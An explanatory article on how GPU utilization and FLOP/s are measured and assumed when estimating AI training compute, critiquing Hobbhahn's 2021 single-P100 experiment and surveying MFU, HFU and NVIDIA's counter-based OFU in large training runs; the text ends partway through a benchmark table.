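# Measuring FLOP/s empirically and GPU utilization assumptions in AI compute estimates

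## What does GPU utilization mean, and why do compute estimates need it?

GPU utilization is the share of a graphics processor's peak arithmetic speed that a program achieves. A GPU contains thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Developers train most large neural networks on GPUs or similar chips, such as Google's TPUs. Each chip's data sheet lists its peak speed, but training runs are slower, often running at less than half that speed, and utilization varies from run to run.

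People outside engineering care about the shortfall because it affects estimates of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers use training compute to compare AI systems across years, and officials who apply the EU's AI Act use it as a rough proxy for what a model can do. Developers often leave it out of their papers. An outsider who knows only how many GPUs a developer ran, and for how long, needs a utilization figure to estimate training compute. Most estimators assume a figure, but in 2021 the researcher Marius Hobbhahn tried to measure utilization on a single GPU.

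### FLOP, FLOP/s and the data-sheet peak

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. Training compute is an amount of work, measured in FLOP, while a chip's peak performance is a speed, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s) and usually given in trillions (TFLOP/s). Many authors write "FLOPS" for either, so readers have to work out the meaning from context.

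Chip makers calculate the peak from the design of the chip. As NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* explains, it is the number of processing blocks on the chip ("streaming multiprocessors"), times the operations each block can do in one clock cycle, times the clock speed. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, work this out for NVIDIA's H100, a common data-center GPU:

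132 blocks × 4,096 FLOP per cycle × 1.83 billion cycles per second ≈ 989 TFLOP/s

This holds only for 16-bit numbers. Chips can store and multiply numbers at different precisions, called number formats. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 and BF16 use 16, and FP8 uses 8. Shorter numbers let the same chip do more operations per cycle, so the H100's peak doubles to 1,978 TFLOP/s in FP8 and falls to about 495 in TF32, a trimmed version of FP32. The peak also depends on which circuits do the work. Each H100 block can do 4,096 FP16 operations per cycle on its Tensor Cores, which only multiply matrices, but only 256 FP32 operations per cycle on its general-purpose units. A peak figure for the H100 is therefore of little use unless it specifies the format. The data sheet also lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for BF16 with an asterisk. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*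 from Google DeepMind, warns that this figure assumes "structured sparsity", in which a fixed share of the matrix entries are zero. The peak for ordinary dense training is half that.

A utilization estimate can also be off by a factor of two if its operation count and peak follow different counting conventions. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying an input by a weight and adding the result to a running total. GPUs do both steps in a single instruction, the fused multiply-add (FMA). NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* counts an FMA as two operations, so multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes 2 × M × N × K FLOP. Published peaks follow the same rule. But some profilers (programs that record what other software does as it runs) count an FMA as one FLOP, as *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, published in 2022 by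 the research organization Epoch AI, pointed out. Someone who takes the operation count from such a profiler and the peak from a data sheet will get half the true utilization.

### Counting the operations

There are two standard ways to estimate training compute, and OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* used both in 2018. The more direct one is to count operations:

training compute ≈ FLOP in one forward pass × 3 × number of examples × passes over the data

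The forward pass calculates the network's output from an input. During training, a backward pass follows, which calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* shows why the backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass, which is where the factor of three comes from.

Take one layer, which multiplies its inputs A by a matrix of weights B to give outputs C = AB. For every token (a word or piece of a word), each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per weight. In the backward pass the layer starts from the gradient of the error with respect to its outputs, dL/dC, and has to compute two more gradients:

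- the gradient with respect to its weights, Aᵀ(dL/dC), from which the optimizer updates B;
- the gradient with respect to its inputs, (dL/dC)Bᵀ, from which the previous layer starts its own backward pass.

Both are matrix multiplications of the same size as the forward one, so each costs another 2 FLOP per weight per token. That makes 2 forward and 4 backward, or 6 in all, and for a dense language model, one that uses all its weights on every token, the whole estimate shrinks to

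training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

which is the form that *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) adopted. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The 2:1 ratio is an approximation. The first layer has no layer before it and can skip the input gradient, so its ratio is 1:1. Updating the weights also takes compute, which is trivial when the network processes many examples between updates but noticeable when it processes few. In an analysis for Epoch AI, Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla found that these effects can move the ratio anywhere between 1:1 and 3:1, but that deep networks with large batches stay close to 2:1. Their measurements agreed with the theory, although they did not fully trust the profiler they used.

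The formula with the 6 also leaves out part of the attention mechanism, the step in which a language model compares each token with the others in its context. This omission rarely matters. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that the ratio of the missing operations to the rest is about T/(8D), where T is the context length in tokens and D is the width of the model. At a width of 8,000, the two are equal only when the context reaches about 64,000 tokens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also leaves out these operations, which came to about 2% of the total in pretraining. A larger error is possible with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks. For these models, the estimate should count only the parameters that are active for a given token, as the Beam report does.

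### Working from the hardware

Operation counting needs the size of the model and the amount of data. A developer may keep both secret and still mention its chips and its schedule. In that case the estimator can use

training compute ≈ number of GPUs × time × peak FLOP/s × utilization rate

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how the organization fills in its database, gives ImageGPT as an example. Its developer disclosed that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the equivalent of one V100 GPU running for 2,500 days. The V100 has a 16-bit peak of 125 TFLOP/s, so a utilization of 0.3 gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The GPU-days come from the developer and the peak from NVIDIA, but Epoch assumed the utilization and the 16-bit format. The estimate is proportional to utilization, so at 0.45 it would be 50% higher. For this reason, Epoch AI prefers counting operations to estimating from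 GPU time whenever it has the details to do so. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission's research center published, describes the same two approaches for the AI Act.

When a developer publishes the inputs to both methods, each can check the other. For AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, OpenAI counted operations and got about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Its hardware estimate, based on two GPUs running for five and a half days at an assumed 33% utilization, was 5.0 × 10¹⁷, which is very close, perhaps by luck. For a later project, Neural Architecture Search, the hardware estimate was about 40% above the count. Both pairs of estimates agree within the factor of two or three that OpenAI was aiming for.

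The check also works in reverse. EleutherAI's *transformer math* combines the two methods in one equation, in which the hardware's achieved speed times the training time equals 6 × parameters × tokens. Anyone who knows the parameter count, token count and training time can solve for the achieved speed, then divide it by the peak speed to get the utilization.

### Busy time, MFU and HFU

NVIDIA's command-line tool nvidia-smi and many monitoring dashboards also use "GPU utilization" as the name for a quite different percentage. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* defines it as the percentage of time in the last sample period "during which one or more kernels was executing on the GPU". A kernel is a single function running on the chip, and a sample period lasts at most a second. The GPU counts as busy even if only one kernel is running on one of the chip's blocks and it spends the whole period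 waiting for data.

A GPU can be busy much of the time while running far below its peak speed. In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) trained small language models on six GPUs, one at a time, with batch sizes from 1 to 128. On the AMD chip, the vendor's tool showed 100% busy time at every batch size. The five NVIDIA chips showed 40–55% at a batch size of 1. Achieved speed was only about 1% of peak at that batch size, and rose to 28–44%, depending on the chip, at a batch size of 128.

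To get at useful speed, engineers now mostly report model FLOPs utilization, or MFU. The definition comes from the 2022 paper in which Aakanksha Chowdhery and colleagues at Google presented the language model PaLM. MFU is the number of tokens per second that a run processes, divided by the number it would process if the chips ran at their peak:

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) / peak FLOP/s

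*Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) follows PaLM in calculating the FLOP per token as 6 × the number of parameters, plus a term for attention. This count includes only the operations the model's mathematics requires, regardless of how the software carries them out.

Hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU) counts every operation the chip executes. It differs from model FLOPs utilization (MFU) mainly because of memory limits. The backward pass uses the intermediate results of the forward pass ("activations"), and storing all of them can take more memory than the GPUs have. Many runs therefore discard some activations and recompute them later. Only HFU counts this repeated work. Recomputing all the activations adds an extra forward pass, which raises the compute from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token.

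Suppose one NVIDIA A100 GPU, which has a 16-bit peak of 312 TFLOP/s, trains a 1-billion-parameter model at 15,600 tokens per second and recomputes all activations.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Busy time in nvidia-smi | some kernel is always running | 100% |
| MFU | 6 × 10⁹ × 15,600 = 93.6 TFLOP/s, out of 312 | 30% |
| HFU | 8 × 10⁹ × 15,600 = 124.8 TFLOP/s, out of 312 | 40% |

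This GPU does 8.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP of work on the model in a day. An estimator who put the 100% figure into the hardware formula would get 2.7 × 10¹⁹, more than three times the correct amount. Using the 40% figure would give an answer a third too high for comparison with 6 × parameters × tokens.

HFU can also stay almost unchanged when training gets faster. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) introduced ways to avoid most of the repeated work. On a model with a trillion parameters, these cut the time per training step from 94.4 to 71.5 seconds, making training roughly 30% faster. MFU rose to 56.3%, from about 43% as implied by the step times. HFU was 57.0% afterwards, but it had already been about 57% because the earlier count included a full extra forward pass.

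Both measures depend on the choice of peak. Pedersen and colleagues followed a run on 6,144 GPUs that switched at times from a mixture of 4-, 8- and 16-bit formats to BF16 alone. The speed in FLOP/s stayed about the same, but MFU rose because that speed was divided by BF16's lower peak. A utilization rate is safe to use only with the peak it was calculated from.

### Why no run reaches the peak

A GPU reaches its peak only if every arithmetic unit has numbers to work on in every cycle, and memory is often too slow to supply them. The V100 can do 125 trillion operations per second but can fetch only about 900 billion bytes per second from its main memory, so it has to perform about 139 operations on each byte to stay busy. NVIDIA gives the example of a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs. The layer does 315 operations per byte on a batch of 512 examples, which is more than enough, but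 only 1 on a single example, which leaves the arithmetic units mostly idle. Simple steps such as setting negative values to zero do too few operations per byte at any batch size.

Large models add communication between GPUs. Those that share a model must exchange partial results, and those that train copies of it on different data must combine their gradients at every update. When some of this communication cannot happen in the background, the arithmetic stops until it finishes. The slowdown can be small. In *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, going from 280 to 2,240 GPUs by adding copies of a 530-billion-parameter model lowered MFU only from 56.0% to 54.2%. Those GPUs were in a supercomputer with fast links, and a slower network would lower MFU more.

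Some of the loss occurs because work doesn't always divide evenly across a GPU. The GPU splits a large matrix multiplication into tiles and assigns them to its blocks. The A100 has 108 blocks, so 108 tiles fill it exactly. In an example from NVIDIA, widening one matrix from 1,536 to 1,544 columns raises the number of tiles to 117. The last nine tiles need a second round, which takes almost as long as the first but leaves 99 blocks idle, so throughput falls by roughly half.

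Even a job that avoids all of this is limited by the chip's clock speed. The H100's peak is calculated at 1,830 MHz, but the chip slows down to stay within its power and heat limits. Pedersen and colleagues recorded an average of 1,352 MHz during a long series of large BF16 multiplications. At that speed, an H100 that wasted no cycles would reach only 74% of its data-sheet peak. How To Scale Your Model gives a slightly higher practical ceiling for H100s, at around 80–85%.

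## How did Hobbhahn measure utilization in 2021, and do his figures hold up?

In *How to measure FLOP/s for Neural Networks empirically?* (2021), Hobbhahn reported that most of the networks he trained reached between 0.3 and 0.75 of the GPU's peak speed, while two reached only about 0.04. The range depends on a doubtful assumption about number formats and may be too low by a factor of two. He blamed the two low figures on a counting error, but the low utilization was probably real.

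### The experiment

Hobbhahn needed utilization rates for different networks and GPUs for a project called "Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning". He trained 13 image classifiers in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks: five versions of ResNet, four versions of VGG, Wide ResNet-50-2, AlexNet, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0. All 13 are convolutional networks, whose main layers slide small filters across an image, multiply the values under each filter by its weights and add up the products.

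The network had to sort color images of 224 × 224 pixels into ten classes. Some measurements used a single batch of random data, with batch size varying between measurements, and others used the 10,000 test images of CIFAR10, a standard image dataset. All measurements ran on one Tesla P100, which seemed to be the default GPU in Google Colab, an online programming service.

Hobbhahn could measure the running time easily, but counting FLOPs was harder. Four tools (fvcore, ptflops, pthflops and PyTorch's own profiler) count the operations in the forward pass but not in the backward pass, which accounts for about two thirds of the work. To count both, he used a profiler that works with NVIDIA's Nsight Systems, a method he called profiler_nvtx. He also tried NVIDIA's DLProf, but could not install it in Colab and got no FLOP figures from it on a second computer.

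He then calculated utilization in four ways. Each divides a FLOP count by the GPU time multiplied by the P100's peak speed, and they differ in where the count comes from:

| Estimate | FLOP count |
|---|---|
| Theory | fvcore's count for the forward pass, times 3 |
| One | profiler_nvtx, forward and backward pass on a single example |
| Batch | profiler_nvtx, forward and backward pass on one batch |
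| Epoch | profiler_nvtx, one full pass over the data |

### What the profiler got wrong

On a forward pass with a single image, the first four tools nearly always agreed, but profiler_nvtx sometimes gave a much lower count. For some networks, its count per image also changed with the batch size. That count should stay the same, because a batch of 64 images takes 64 times as many operations as one image.

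Hobbhahn went through AlexNet's operations one by one to find out why profiler_nvtx and fvcore gave different FLOP counts. Some of the difference came from convention, since the profiler counts a fused multiply-add as two FLOP and fvcore counts it as one. He halved the profiler's figures to match. But the profiler had also recorded some operations as zero FLOP and counted others more than once, including one in VGG13 that it counted 16 times.

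After Hobbhahn deleted the repeated entries, the counts were somewhat more consistent across batch sizes. He couldn't restore the missing operations, so his final figures still contain some undercounts.

Hobbhahn saw no apparent reason for the repeats, but they may come from the design of the profiler, which the companion post identifies as PyProf. *PyProf* (Agrawal and Kolodziej, 2020) explains that the program records each PyTorch operation and the shapes of its inputs, and uses these to calculate a FLOP figure for every kernel that the GPU runs. It does not read FLOP from the chip. One convolution can launch several kernels. If PyProf assigns the whole convolution's FLOP to each of them, it will count the same work several times. This is a guess that nobody seems to have confirmed.

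### What he found

After the cleanup, most utilization rates fell between 0.3 and 0.75. The theory estimate was often close to the batch and epoch estimates. Processing a single example was much less efficient. MobileNet and EfficientNet had low utilization rates on all four estimates.

The cleaned profiler data led to a total similar to three times fvcore's count, which suggests that tripling fvcore's count is about right. But the agreement between methods is weaker support for the utilization figures than it seems, because all four estimates use the same peak speed and the same convention for multiply-adds. A mistake in either would shift all four in the same direction.

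Batch size made little difference once the batches were reasonably large. Hobbhahn compared batch sizes on five networks, and larger batches shortened training slightly in all but VGG13, an exception he could not explain. He had expected a bigger effect. One possible reason, he suggested, was that he had measured GPU time instead of wall-clock time, and GPU time could hide overhead that large batches normally reduce. This also matters to anyone who applies his rates to the GPU-hours a developer reports, because those usually include time the chip spent waiting for data or other software, which GPU time leaves out.

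Hobbhahn had no earlier experience of estimating FLOP and wrote, "It is very possible that I made rookie mistakes." When a reader later asked whether the profilers had become more accurate, he replied that he had not tested them since.

### The backward pass

Hobbhahn also used the experiment to check the 2:1 rule for the backward pass. Convolutions and ordinary fully connected layers had a ratio of 2:1. Simple steps such as setting negative values to zero had a ratio of 1:1, but they require so little computation that the overall ratio stayed near 2:1. MobileNet and EfficientNet were again outliers.

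In the companion post for Epoch AI, Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla built small networks to show the exceptions. One had three layers of weights and took a whole image as input, which put nearly all its weights in the first layer. As the batch grew, its backward-to-forward compute ratio fell toward 1:1. Another took a single number as input, so almost all its weights were in later layers. With a tiny batch, updating the weights took about as much work as the forward pass, and the ratio reached 3:1. With larger batches, it fell to 2:1.

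In a small convolutional network, the ratio did not visibly change with batch size. Convolutions reuse each weight at many positions in the image, so updating the weights is a negligible share of the work. Depth mattered more. The ratio was well below 2:1 with no intermediate layers and approached 2:1 as the network got deeper.

The choice of optimizer, the rule for updating the weights, can also raise the ratio. Plain gradient descent needs 2 FLOP per weight for each update, while the authors estimate that the popular Adam optimizer needs about 18. A reader of the post questioned that figure, but even 18 FLOP per weight makes little difference with large batches. None of these exceptions makes the theory estimate much less accurate for the 13 classifiers, which are mostly deep convolutional networks.

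### Did training run in half precision?

Hobbhahn counted a multiply-add as one operation, while NVIDIA counts it as two in its peak speeds, so his utilization rates should have come out at half their true value. He argued that PyTorch canceled this difference by doubling the speed, because it automatically converts 32-bit numbers to 16-bit ones during training.

Suppose that N is the number of multiply-adds, t is the time and P is the P100's peak in FP32. Its 16-bit peak is 2P. The correct utilization is then

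- 2N / (t × 2P) = N / (t × P) if training ran in 16 bits;
- 2N / (t × P), which is twice as much, if training ran in 32 bits.

His argument makes sense if he calculated N / (t × P), which is correct only in the 16-bit case.

PyTorch does not make this switch by itself. PyTorch's documentation tells users who want 16-bit training to combine two tools, autocast and GradScaler. The examples in PyTorch's *Automatic Mixed Precision package* create the model "in default precision" and then explicitly wrap the forward pass in autocast. NVIDIA's *Profiling and Optimizing Deep Neural Networks with DLProf and PyProf* describes the same behavior in practice. A ResNet50 in PyTorch ran in FP32, with a forward pass of 188.4 milliseconds on an A100. Mixed precision came only after the engineers added an option to the command, and the time then fell to 72.86 milliseconds. (Part of that gain came from the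 A100's Tensor Cores, which the older P100 lacks.)

Hobbhahn does not mention turning on autocast. If his code did not turn it on and he divided by the FP32 peak, the rates double and the range becomes 0.6 to 1.5. This correction is an inference from his reasoning and the documentation, and he has not made it himself. His profiler output could resolve the question, since PyProf lists the number format for each kernel.

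A utilization of 1.5 sounds impossible, and it would be if the GPU carried out every multiplication that fvcore counts. But there are faster ways to compute a convolution. Lavin and Gray (2015), in *Fast Algorithms for Convolutional Neural Networks*, adapted a method from the mathematician Shmuel Winograd. Take a filter with three weights, g₀, g₁ and g₂, that slides along four inputs, d₀ to d₃, and produces two outputs. The direct method needs six multiplications. Winograd's method needs four:

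- m₁ = (d₀ − d₂) × g₀
- m₂ = (d₁ + d₂) × (g₀ + g₁ + g₂)/2
- m₃ = (d₂ − d₁) × (g₀ − g₁ + g₂)/2
- m₄ = (d₁ − d₃) × g₂

The two outputs are m₁ + m₂ + m₃ and m₂ − m₃ − m₄. The method can compute the sums of weights once and reuse them across the image, and it can reuse the sums of inputs for every filter, so the extra additions add little work in a large layer. With 3 × 3 filters and a 2 × 2 block of outputs, it takes 16 multiplications instead of 36, a reduction by a factor of 2.25. A version for larger blocks reduces multiplications by a factor of four. Both gradient calculations in the backward pass can also use the method.

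Lavin and Gray ran the convolutional layers of a 19-layer VGG network on a GPU with an FP32 peak of 6.96 TFLOP/s. They divided the direct method's operation count by the running time and got 9.49 TFLOP/s, or 136% of the peak. These were FP32 calculations on a type of network that Hobbhahn also tested.

By 2021 the shortcut was standard. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *RepVGG* that cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network routines, enables it by default. They measured 38.1 TFLOP/s on a GTX 1080 Ti for a large layer with 3 × 3 filters, again using the direct count, but only 9.4 to 10.6 TFLOP/s for layers with other filter sizes. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Why does Winograd algorithm speedup convolution* points out that PyTorch can also time the available methods and choose the fastest.

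So rates above 1 are not a reason to reject the FP32 explanation. Still, 1.5 would be high for a complete training step, which includes many operations that the shortcut does not speed up. If the explanation is right, the VGG networks and the smaller ResNets should have the highest rates, because they consist mostly of 3 × 3 convolutions, and ResNet50 should have lower rates, because it has many 1 × 1 convolutions.

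The shortcut might explain why the profiler counted one VGG13 operation 16 times. Lavin and Gray's version turns a convolution into 16 matrix multiplications, and if these ran as separate kernels, PyProf could have counted the whole layer's FLOP for each one. The matching number may also be a coincidence.

### Why MobileNet and EfficientNet came out low

Hobbhahn assumed that the profiler had miscounted the "inverted bottleneck" layers in these two networks. That may explain their odd backward-to-forward ratios, but it cannot explain their low utilization, because the theory estimate was also low and takes its count from fvcore, not from profiler_nvtx. Fvcore agreed with the three other forward-pass counters. If its count was roughly right, the two networks really did have low utilization.

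Inverted bottlenecks reduce arithmetic but use GPUs inefficiently. The input to a convolutional layer is a stack of grids, called channels, and a standard filter combines all of them. An inverted bottleneck splits that work into steps that need less arithmetic in total. A 1 × 1 ("pointwise") convolution mixes the channels and increases their number, a "depthwise" convolution filters each channel separately, and another pointwise convolution reduces the number again. The depthwise step does very little arithmetic, but the GPU must still read and write every channel.

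Lavin (2024), in *On the Efficiency of Convolutional Neural Networks*, gives formulas for the operations that each kind of layer performs per byte of memory traffic. For a layer with 256 channels in and out, large batches and 16-bit numbers, they work out as follows:

| Layer | FLOP per byte |
|---|---|
| Standard convolution, 3 × 3 | 1,152 |
| Pointwise convolution, 1 × 1 | 128 |
| Depthwise convolution, 3 × 3 | 4.5 |

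The P100 has no Tensor Cores, so it needs fewer operations per byte than the V100's 139 to keep its compute units busy. But depthwise convolution's 4.5 is very low for any modern GPU, and FP32 halves it to 2.25. Adding channels does not raise this ratio, because each depthwise filter still processes only one channel. *Composable and Modular Code Generation in MLIR* (2022) reports that memory bandwidth also limits depthwise convolution on modern server processors.

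Lavin also measured the effect on an NVIDIA A5000, where EfficientNet models reached only 5–8% of peak when classifying images in batches of 128. ConvNeXt, another convolutional network, reached up to 35%. Both have depthwise layers, but EfficientNet's are where the network has the most channels, while ConvNeXt's are where it has fewer.

Ding and colleagues offer a closer comparison, because they worked in FP32 on a GPU without Tensor Cores. VGG-16 needs 8.4 times as many operations as EfficientNet-B3 but ran 1.8 times faster, so it performed about 15 times as many counted operations per second, partly because of Winograd's method. The gap between Hobbhahn's ordinary networks and his outliers was similar, at roughly 8 to 19 times. The dispute over half precision does not affect this comparison, because it would change all his rates by the same factor.

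Both of these tests ran networks that had already been trained. The best evidence for training comes from Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2018), who trained the original MobileNet on a GTX 1080 Ti in *Diagonalwise Refactorization*. In Caffe, an older library, the depthwise layers did 3% of the multiply-adds but took 83% of the time. In PyTorch, a batch of 64 images took 812 milliseconds. MobileNet needs about 570 million multiply-adds per image in the forward pass, so a training step on that batch takes about 219 billion FLOP. PyTorch therefore ran at 0.27 TFLOP/s, less than 3% of the speed that Ding and colleagues got from the same GPU model with a plain 1 × 1 convolution. TensorFlow took 241 milliseconds, or about 9% of that speed.

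The software also slowed depthwise convolutions, because the PyTorch versions that Qin and colleagues tested processed the channels one at a time and left most of the GPU idle. The researchers rewrote each depthwise convolution as a standard one by placing its weights in a large matrix and filling the rest with zeros. This added multiplications by zero but made training 5.4 times faster in PyTorch. Later software may have handled depthwise layers better by the time Hobbhahn ran his test, so his figure of 0.04 reflects both the networks and the software of the time. *The Ramifications of Making Deep Neural Networks Compact* (2020) attributes MobileNet's delays partly to waiting for memory and partly to instructions that had to wait for one another, and larger batches reduced only the memory delays.

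Another reason Google's TPUs run these layers inefficiently is that the chips multiply matrices on a fixed grid of arithmetic units. In *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators*, Zhang, Huda and colleagues (2021) calculate that a 3 × 3 depthwise convolution can fill at most 9 of the 128 rows in such a grid under the usual way of assigning the work.

If Hobbhahn did train in FP32, the outliers' corrected utilization would be about 0.08, which is still low and close to the other measurements. Better software can raise utilization. Lavin designed a network from layers that need similarly little computation, wrote kernels that kept each block's intermediate results on the chip, and reached 47–55% of peak.

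### From one P100 to large language models

These results are a poor guide to the utilization of a large language model training run. Hobbhahn used one GPU, so he lost no time to communication between chips, and he measured GPU time, which leaves out some of the waiting that reported GPU-hours include. His P100 was also easier to keep busy than newer chips, because Tensor Cores have made arithmetic much faster while memory speed has grown less. All three differences would tend to make his utilization rates higher than those of a large run.

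The top of his range is especially hard to apply to language models, because they cannot use Winograd's method to exceed the peak. The method saves work when neighboring positions of a filter share inputs. Most of the arithmetic in a language model is ordinary matrix multiplication, which has no such overlap. In tests by Ding and colleagues, the method did not speed up 1 × 1 convolution, which is mathematically the same operation as matrix multiplication.

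Hobbhahn's 13 networks ran on the same chip with the same software library, yet their utilization differed by more than a factor of ten. An estimator who assumed 0.3 utilization for MobileNet's GPU-hours would have overstated its training compute about sevenfold by Hobbhahn's figures, or about fourfold if his rates need doubling. Large language models resemble one another much more than MobileNet resembles VGG, but an estimator still needs to know what kind of network was running before applying a rate measured on another.

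The method behind Hobbhahn's theory estimate is more useful elsewhere than his specific figures. It calculates utilization the same way as MFU, but uses three times fvcore's FLOP count instead of 6 × parameters × tokens. It does not need a profiler to count the backward pass, and it gave believable results even for the two networks whose low rates he distrusted.

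## How is utilization measured now, and what do large training runs reach?

Most developers now calculate MFU with a formula that counts their model's operations, and in May 2026 NVIDIA engineers added a method that uses counters in the chip. Well-tuned runs of dense models have reached 40–55% of peak. Recent mixture-of-experts runs are often nearer 20%, and including interruptions, reinforcement learning and idle chips lowers the average further.

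### Formulas and counters

Training software such as NVIDIA's Megatron-LM can report MFU while a model trains, but only if someone has written a correct formula for that model's operations. Pedersen and colleagues wanted a figure for every job on a group of NVIDIA's internal clusters, where about 80% of GPU-hours had no MFU at all. Their measure, Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU), needs no count of the model's operations:

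OFU = share of cycles in which the Tensor Cores are active × (actual clock speed / maximum clock speed)

The second factor accounts for chips that slow down to save power. Suppose an H100's Tensor Cores are active in 40% of cycles and its clock averages 1,464 MHz, against a maximum of 1,830 MHz. OFU is then 0.40 × 0.80 = 32%.

OFU ignores arithmetic outside the Tensor Cores, but that arithmetic is only about 0.2% of the total in a typical transformer layer. A bigger difference from MFU is that OFU includes wasted work. When a matrix does not divide evenly into tiles, the GPU fills the gaps with zeros and multiplies those too. In 500 random FP16 matrix multiplications on an H100, OFU missed the true rate by an average of 1.9 percentage points. Correcting for the padding cut the error to 0.06 points.

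OFU also includes recomputed activations, so it is closer to HFU than to MFU. For an 8-billion-parameter video model on 256 GB200 GPUs, the reported MFU was 26%, while OFU was 34%. The 26% was correct, because MFU excludes recomputed work by definition. Pedersen and colleagues treat it as a mistake because the formula left out the repeated forward pass, and adding that pass raised the reported figure to 33%.

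### Miscounted operations

The NVIDIA team compared the two measures on 608 training jobs that ran on H100s in August and September 2025, using between 8 and 5,888 GPUs each. Mean MFU was 25.1% and mean OFU was 25.0%, but they were this close because errors in opposite directions canceled out. On individual jobs, the measures differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points, and their correlation was only 0.53. The correlation rose to 0.78 when the team excluded 82 jobs for which Megatron-LM had miscounted the operations.

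One of these jobs used 288 GPUs to train a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Its reported MFU of 54.27% made it look like one of the most efficient jobs on the clusters, but the counters measured 25.58%. The model represented each token as 2,048 numbers and compressed them to 512 before sending the token to its experts. Megatron-LM calculated the experts' work as if they received all 2,048, which inflated the operation count about threefold. Correcting the formula lowered the MFU to 18.45%.

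That still leaves a gap of seven points, more than padding usually causes. Recomputing activations may explain it, since a full extra forward pass would raise 18.45% to 24.6%, but this is a guess. Using the original 54% in the hardware formula would have overstated the job's training compute about threefold.

The other miscount affected models that had several types of layer. Megatron-LM treated every layer as ordinary attention plus a dense network, and reported 24.51% utilization when OFU was 15.56%. After a correction, the two measures agreed to within one percentage point on similar runs.

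Pedersen and colleagues conclude that large gaps consistently came from bad formulas, not from the counters. Their data do not fully support this, because even without the 82 jobs, the measures differed by more than ten points in about one job in six. The measures agreed better on large jobs, with an average difference below five points in every group with at least 768 GPUs.

### Runs that mix number formats

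A run that does some of its work in 4-bit or 8-bit numbers and the rest in BF16 has no single data-sheet peak. Pedersen and colleagues calculate an effective peak from the time each part would take at its own top speed:

effective peak = total FLOP / (FLOP in format A / peak of A + FLOP in format B / peak of B + …)

A GB200 has a peak of about 2,500 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 10,000 in NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format. If a run does half its operations in each, the effective peak is 4,000 TFLOP/s. The simple average, 6,250, is too high because the BF16 half takes four times as long as the NVFP4 half.

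Suppose this run achieves 1,000 TFLOP/s, an MFU of 25%. If it switches to BF16 alone and trains at the same speed, its MFU rises to 40%. Engineers made this switch for debugging in NVIDIA's 6,144-GPU run, and OFU rose along with MFU because Tensor Cores need more cycles to do the same operations in BF16. The two measures stayed within about a percentage point of each other on average in both precision modes.

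Some researchers divide throughput by the BF16 peak even when training in another format. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports "BF16 MFU" for 4-bit training, as a measure of useful speed rather than of how busy the Tensor Cores are. This figure can exceed 100%. In NVIDIA's *Performance*, a page of benchmarks for its training software, Llama 3.1 405B runs at 2,734 TFLOP/s per GPU in NVFP4 on 256 GB200s, which is 27% of the NVFP4 peak and 109% of the BF16 peak.

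### Dense models

Epoch AI collected several early utilization figures in its guide to estimating compute. GPT-3, from 2020, reached about 25%. In 2021, researchers from NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft who were trying to maximize utilization reached 43–52% with Megatron-LM. Google's LaMDA reached 56.5% soon afterwards. These figures predate the standard definition of MFU, so some may include recomputed work.

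Software alone can change utilization a great deal. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports tests on NVIDIA's own H100 cluster. For a GPT-3-sized model on 128 H100s, MFU in BF16 rose from 34% in January 2024 to 54% that December. The hardware was the same, but NVIDIA's engineers had improved the libraries for matrix multiplication and for communication between GPUs.

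Utilization is lower in FP8 than in BF16, though training is faster. In these benchmarks, Llama 3 405B reached about 54% in BF16 and 43% in FP8. Multiplying by the H100's peak for each format gives roughly 530 and 850 TFLOP/s per GPU. Both utilization rates held steady as the cluster grew from 576 to 2,304 GPUs. Llama 3 70B's FP8 utilization fell slightly, from 38.1% on 64 GPUs to 35.5% on 2,048.

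Meta's actual training run in 2024 was less efficient than the benchmark. Patel and Nishball give its MFU as 41% in BF16, on about 16,000 H100s. This may be partly because the cluster was much larger, and partly because Meta trained the model before software improvements later in 2024.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to run at high utilization because each token needs less arithmetic but more communication. NVIDIA explains in its announcement of a 2026 speed record that the experts are spread over many GPUs, so each mixture-of-experts layer has to send tokens to them and gather the results in both the forward and backward passes.

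NVIDIA's benchmarks allow a comparison of dense and mixture-of-experts models on the same chips. The results below come from software releases of late 2025 and early 2026. The shares of peak throughput assume that the H100 peaks at 989 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 1,978 in 8-bit formats, and the GB300 at 2,500 and 5,000. MXFP8 is a variant of FP8.

| Model | Type | GPUs | Format | TFLOP/s per GPU | Share of peak |
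|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Dense | 1,024 H100s | FP8 | 784 | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Dense | 256 GB300s | FP8 | 2,585 | 52% |
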